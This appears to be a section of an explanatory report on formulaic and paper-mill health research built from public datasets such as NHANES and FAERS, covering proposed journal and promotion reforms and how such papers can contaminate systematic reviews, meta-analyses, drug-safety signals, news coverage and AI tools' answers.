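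In Aberystwyth University's *AI fuels surge in questionable health research, study warns* (2025), Reyer Zwiggelaar, who worked on the Suchak study, suggested the milder step of having data providers track how people use their data. They could do this with a free, automatic register that gives users a number as soon as they enter a research question. Journals would then ask for that number.

Such a register would not stop anyone from using the data. A paper mill could enter thousands of questions, but those entries would give some idea of how many tests were run to find the published links, which Suchak and colleagues could not determine for depression. Registering would take honest users a few minutes. People who had already downloaded the files could ignore the register unless journals required it.

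### Treating simple associations as already known

Another proposal would remove the reward for reporting simple associations by listing them in a public table. Journals could then treat these results as already known and refuse to publish them as new findings.

Stender and colleagues already take this position on two-sample genetic studies, and the *Journal of Global Health* takes the same position on repackaged estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study. GRABDROP still welcomes papers that use those estimates to test a new hypothesis or improve a method.

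The atlas by Patel and colleagues could serve the same purpose for NHANES. An editor who received a paper on blood cadmium and body mass index could look up the pair in a minute and ask the authors what their paper added. A good answer might be a trial, a follow-up of the same people over time, or a convincing reason to adjust for something the atlas left out.

This would be more efficient than arguing about the merits of each manuscript, and no one would have to judge whether the author used AI or bought the paper. An honest beginner and a paper mill would get the same answer, which seems fair since they would have submitted the same result.

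However, someone would have to build and maintain tables for each dataset, and the atlas doesn't cover diagnoses such as depression. The result for a pair can also change depending on which variables are in the model, as it did for calcium and bone density. A table entry may therefore not be final, and an author with a better model should be able to challenge it.

Calling these associations "known" is also risky, because the entry for a pair might be a fluke or the result of confounding, and a clinician could mistake an entry in an official-looking table for proof. It would be safer for journals to say that a result is already available, which is enough reason to reject the paper and implies nothing about whether the link is causal.

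### Changing what earns a promotion

All of these measures try to stop papers that people still have strong reasons to write. Another group of proposals would reduce the demand.

In November 2025, a group of researchers set out the Stockholm Declaration in *Reformation of science publishing*. They criticise a "reputation economy" in which the number of papers and citations often counts for more than the quality of the research, and publishers for earning profits of 25 to 35% from it. A follow-up a year later, *The Stockholm Declaration advocates a broad approach for reformation of science publishing*, recommends that institutions reward quality over quantity and stop ranking researchers by measures such as citation counts. It also recommends that they reject author fees that are unreasonable or not transparent, and support journals that charge neither authors nor readers.

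*AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, a January 2026 editorial in the neuroscience journal *eNeuro*, makes a similar appeal, urging readers to press their own institutions to judge quality instead of quantity. It concedes that a journal can't reform the system alone. *eNeuro* already publishes negative results and registered reports. For a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the results exist, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results. Authors then gain nothing by searching for a significant result. If the dataset is public, though, they could have looked at the data before submitting the plan.

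Changing promotion rules has an advantage over a journal policy, because authors can't avoid the new rules by switching to another dataset or publisher. If a hospital stopped counting papers for promotion, its doctors would have little reason to buy them. The change would also help researchers who would rather spend two years on one good study.

A committee can compare 200 applicants' publication lists in an afternoon, but reading their work would take weeks. One compromise is to let each applicant submit only their three best papers. The committee would then have a manageable amount to read, and a fourth paper would help an applicant only if it was better than one of those three. Weak candidates could still buy three papers, but buying 30 would be a waste of money.

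Removing one easy measure can push people towards another. American medical students, for example, did more research after their licensing exam stopped giving numerical scores. If universities stop counting papers, they need to decide what they will look at instead.

Lower author fees would have a less certain effect. A journal that charges nobody has no financial reason to accept a bad paper, but it also has less money for staff to screen submissions, and authors can submit to it for free. The change also would not affect all of the papers, because many of the CDC WONDER studies are conference abstracts.

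## What the papers do to medical evidence

New rules for manuscripts don't affect the thousands of formulaic papers already in print. These papers can affect patients only if someone uses them, such as a team writing a systematic review, a drug-safety specialist, a journalist or a patient asking a chatbot for advice. There appears to be no documented case of a patient harmed this way, and no count of the reviews or guidelines that rely on formulaic papers. Researchers have measured how retracted paper-mill articles and retracted clinical trials, two related groups, spread into reviews and guidelines. Similar effects are plausible for formulaic papers, but some of the other feared harms are speculative.

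### Fabricated papers in systematic reviews

Unreliable papers can affect patients most directly through systematic reviews, which guideline panels rely on. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, searched the reference lists of 200,000 life-science reviews from 2013 to 2024 for 10,409 papers that Retraction Watch's database lists as retracted paper-mill products.

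Some reviews cite a paper only as background, so Tang and Cai read the full text of each matching review. They counted a review as contaminated if it relied on the fake paper in its results section or included it in a meta-analysis, which pools several studies into one estimate.

They found 299 contaminated reviews, or about one in 670. Most used a single fake paper, but one used 13. The yearly number of contaminated reviews rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024, possibly because journals had not yet identified and retracted the newest fakes.

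The real contamination rate is probably higher, because Tang and Cai could search only for fakes that journals had already retracted. The screening model by Scancar and colleagues flagged 261,245 cancer papers. Even if 60% of those flags are wrong, about 104,000 suspect papers remain in cancer research alone, ten times as many as Tang and Cai could look for in all fields. Nobody knows how often reviews use these suspect papers, so the contamination rate may not be ten times higher.

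Tang and Cai did not check whether the fakes changed any review's conclusions. In January 2023, when the US government added uterine cancer to its list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks, the federal rule cited a review that used at least five of the fakes. The citation alone doesn't show that the fakes affected the decision.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, tested whether removing retracted trials changed the conclusions of meta-analyses. They started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials, 172 of them from paper mills, and found 847 reviews that had pooled at least one. They then reran 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The pooled result changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. Most conclusions therefore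 held, but those based on only a few studies were more likely to change.

Xu and colleagues also identified 157 guideline documents that drew on reviews with seriously affected results. Some of these guidelines may be unaffected, because a guideline can cite a distorted review without using the distorted part. For example, a guideline on nausea after surgery cited a review in which a comparison of two drugs changed direction once the team removed the retracted trials, but the guideline had not used that comparison.

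Xu and colleagues also write that a single retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average. That average covers only the 312 retracted trials that at least one of these reviews pooled, and leaves out the other three-quarters, which contaminated none.

Formulaic papers could enter reviews in the same way, but they would be much harder to count. Tang and Cai could match reference lists against a database of retractions, but no such database exists for formulaic papers.

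### Counting the same people several times

Redundant papers can distort a meta-analysis even if every number in them is correct. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each study gets a weight based on its standard error (its margin of error is about twice this figure):

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

pooled standard error = 1 / √(sum of the weights)

In a made-up example, an NHANES paper links a blood marker to kidney disease with an odds ratio of 1.22. The log odds ratio is 0.20 and its standard error is 0.10, so the p-value is 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Five other teams then publish the same analysis. A reviewer who treats the six papers as six studies gets the same odds ratio, but the standard error falls to 0.10 / √6, or 0.041, and the p-value falls to about one in a million, although nobody has collected new data.

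The copies can also outvote better evidence. Suppose a study of the same size in another country found no link at all:

| | NHANES result counted once | NHANES result counted six times |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled odds ratio | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Pooled standard error (log scale) | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| p-value | 0.16 | 0.000006 |
| Disagreement between studies (I²) | 50% | 0% |

When the copies are correctly excluded, the two studies disagree and the link is uncertain. Including them makes the link look firmly established. Even I², the usual measure of inconsistency, falls to zero, because six of the seven results are identical.

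Redundant papers are rarely exact copies, but they can overlap heavily. *Association between systemic immune-inflammation index and psoriasis* (Li, Hao and Chen, 2024) commented on a paper that linked this inflammation score to psoriasis using NHANES data from 2009 to 2014. Later that year, *Association Between Systemic Immune‐Inflammation Index and Psoriasis, Psoriasis Comorbidities, and All‐Cause Mortality* (Zhao, Bai and Li, 2024) examined the same link using data from 2003 to 2006 and 2009 to 2014. Its data include all three survey cycles from the paper Li, Hao and Chen discussed, so a meta-analysis that pooled the two studies would count many people twice.

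Double counting has distorted at least one meta-analysis of a treatment. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* cites a case study in which covert duplicate publication led to a 23% overestimate of the treatment's benefit. Redundant NHANES papers could plausibly cause the same harm, but there seems to be no documented case.

Cochrane requires its review teams to group all reports of the same study and count it once. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination* took a similar approach to studies with overlapping groups of patients. It included one study from each overlapping cluster in the main analysis and used the others only to test whether the choice of study affected the results.

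Not every team is this careful. *Procalcitonin in Medullary Thyroid Carcinoma* compared several reviews of a test for thyroid cancer and found that one included two reports that shared a group of patients, while another left them out because of the overlap. Formulaic papers often name the dataset and the years in their titles, so overlap should be easier to spot in them than in hospital studies.

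In August 2026, the GRADE Working Group published advice for people who write systematic reviews. It told them to ask whether a finding is plausible, whether the methods are transparent, and whether the authors seem to have chosen their outcomes in advance. It listed four warning signs: a formulaic title, no pre-registration, an implausibly large effect, and no correction for false discoveries.

These signs justify reading a paper more closely, but not excluding it automatically. Many legitimate survey studies have a standard title and no registered plan. The third sign would miss formulaic papers that report modest, believable effects. The advice doesn't mention overlapping participants, which would be one of the easiest things to check.

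### False alarms about drugs

Papers based on drug-safety reports usually present a reporting odds ratio, which can't show that a drug caused the reported event. Fusaroli and colleagues warn that as the number of these papers grows, some will cause unjustified alarm and real warnings may get lost among the false ones.

The second harm would matter most for rare side effects. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that spontaneous reports may be the main or only source of information about reactions too rare to appear in trials before a drug goes on sale. Spick and colleagues found that 66% of the 2025 papers using FAERS, the American database of such reports, had a Chinese affiliation. Their figures imply a total of about 1,280 FAERS papers that year, or 25 a week. A specialist who gave each one 20 minutes would spend about eight hours a week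 on them.

But regulators can analyse the reports themselves, so they don't depend on journals to find a signal. They can also check a signal against better data, as the FDA did with GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts. Patients and doctors who see an alarming headline can't easily do this. A patient might stop taking a drug they need, though there appears to be no documented case of a formulaic paper leading to this.

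### Health news

A single association, such as "low vitamin D linked to depression", is easy to report in the news because it needs little explanation. But the clearest cases of weak or preliminary research reaching a large audience involve other kinds of study.

In February 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., claimed that a ketogenic diet could "cure" schizophrenia. The researcher Kennedy cited objected, saying he had never claimed a cure. KFF found that social media posts mentioning the diet and schizophrenia had reached their highest level in a year. The research was preliminary rather than formulaic, but the case shows how little control researchers have over a finding once a prominent person repeats it.

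Another paper, in *BMJ Public Health*, did use public data. It drew on international figures on deaths to discuss excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a witness at a US Senate hearing used it to link vaccines to deaths. According to Retraction Watch's *BMJ Group retracts paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality* (2026), Ariel Karlinsky, who helped to create one of the datasets, began asking the journal to retract the paper in June 2024. The journal retracted it on 11 August 2026, citing misinformation in its discussion of possible causes. The paper was not formulaic, but it shows that an analysis of public data can be used in political debate long before a journal retracts it.

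Formulaic papers could plausibly lead to misleading news, and the harm would depend on how readers acted on it. Taking an unnecessary vitamin usually does little harm, but replacing a treatment that works could be dangerous.

### Sound work crowded out

Byrne and Stender cite reports from editors and reviewers that low-value manuscripts had overwhelmed some journals and left less time for work that would benefit readers. The burden on journals has not been precisely measured.

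If each of the 11,577 excess papers in 2025 had two reviewers who spent four hours each, reviewing them took roughly 93,000 hours, or about as long as 50 people work in a year. Conference abstracts would have taken less time than this, and papers that several journals considered would have taken more.

These papers are a small burden on medicine as a whole, since PubMed adds more than a million records a year. But a few journals receive a large share of the manuscripts, and a good paper submitted to one of them could wait longer for reviewers. It is speculative to say that any patient has missed out on a better treatment as a result.

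### AI tools that answer medical questions

An AI model may learn a weak finding from papers in its training data, or an AI tool may find the paper in a search and cite it. Spick and colleagues warn that models trained on corrupted literature will "propagate false science". This claim is speculative, because they did not test it and a few thousand papers are a tiny part of what a large model learns from.

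In the summer of 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant articles, then for a summary of the paper, and then whether and why the journal had retracted it. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for research didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked about the topic, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases.

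Those versions are more than a year old, and newer tools may do better. But even a tool that recognised every retraction would accept most formulaic papers, because journals have not retracted them.

Another test used an invented disease. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team posted two fake preprints and two blog posts about "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. One preprint stated that the entire paper was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were treating the condition as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers also cited the preprints in a journal article, which the journal later retracted.

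The chatbots had no other sources on the disease because it didn't exist. On vitamin D and depression, a chatbot can find randomised trials as well as survey papers, and a good chatbot should give the trials more weight. The risk is probably greater for an obscure pair, such as a new blood index and an uncommon disease, if the only papers about it are formulaic.

Software that counts papers can count redundant ones as extra support. *Diseases 2.0* describes a database that scans the literature for diseases and genes mentioned together, and gives more weight to links that appear in many papers. The database's makers excluded 826 known paper-mill papers to avoid inflating that support, but they couldn't do the same for formulaic papers without a list of them.

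AI tools may already repeat findings from formulaic papers. No published study seems to have tested how often they do so, or whether anyone received worse care as a result.

### Correction and retraction

Journals retract papers in bulk when they suspect a paper mill. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the Taylor & Francis journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone, during an investigation into suspected paper-mill activity and other problems. Web of Science had removed the journal from its index 17 months earlier.

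No comparable count seems to exist for formulaic papers, and retractions are probably rare because editors will seldom find an error to correct. Journals don't normally retract a paper for weaknesses such as failing to adjust for multiple tests. Byrne and Stender recommend that readers publish criticisms of problematic papers and that journals respond quickly with warnings or retractions. For most formulaic papers, a published criticism is more realistic, though people who find the paper may never see the criticism.

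Even clear problems take a long time to fix. Half of the retracted trials that Xu and colleagues studied stayed in the literature for more than 21 months before retraction, and a quarter for more than seven years. Most papers in the audit of fabricated references had received no correction.

Retraction doesn't end a paper's influence either. In Tang and Cai's study, 32% of the uses of paper-mill articles came after the article's retraction. Some review teams may have finished their search before the retraction, since a review can take months to publish. That explanation is less plausible for the 13 uses that came more than 500 days after retraction.

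Guidelines have the same problem. Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, examined 20,553 guidelines and found 107 that cited a paper retracted more than five years earlier. That is only about 0.5%. But when the researchers read 42 citations made after retraction, they found two that expressed doubts about the paper and none that mentioned the retraction. (They could find no retraction notice for four of the 42, so the database had some errors.)

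*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a paper they had used was retracted.

### Reasons to expect a limited effect

Treatment guidelines rest mainly on randomised trials. A meta-analysis of trials can't include an NHANES paper, because NHANES is a survey and doesn't assign participants to treatments. Under the GRADE system, evidence from trials normally starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. A panel deciding whether to recommend vitamin D for depression should therefore give little weight to survey papers that link the two, however many there are.

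This protects well against formulaic papers, though the retracted trials show that it doesn't work against fabrication. It is weaker where trials are impossible. Nobody can ethically assign people to breathe polluted air or swallow cadmium, so panels that assess such risks have to rely on observational studies. Questions about rare side effects and about which patients are likely to die also depend on observational studies. If formulaic papers are distorting any official advice, it is most likely the advice on these topics.

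Many of the papers may also have few readers. A link between two variables that no doctor asks about will probably never come up in a guideline, which limits the damage it can do. But systematic review teams search for every paper on their question, including those hardly anyone has read, so low readership is less of a safeguard on topics such as depression and heart disease, where reviews are common.

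Reviewers can exclude weak papers, and some do so carefully, but the record on retracted papers suggests that this safeguard is unreliable. Of the 847 reviews that pooled retracted trials, 38% were published after at least one of those trials had been retracted, even though anyone can look up a retraction. Cochrane's reviews, which have a reputation for rigour, contained about 17% of the affected meta-analyses. Formulaic papers are harder to exclude because they have no retraction notice, so reviewers have to judge their quality from the text.
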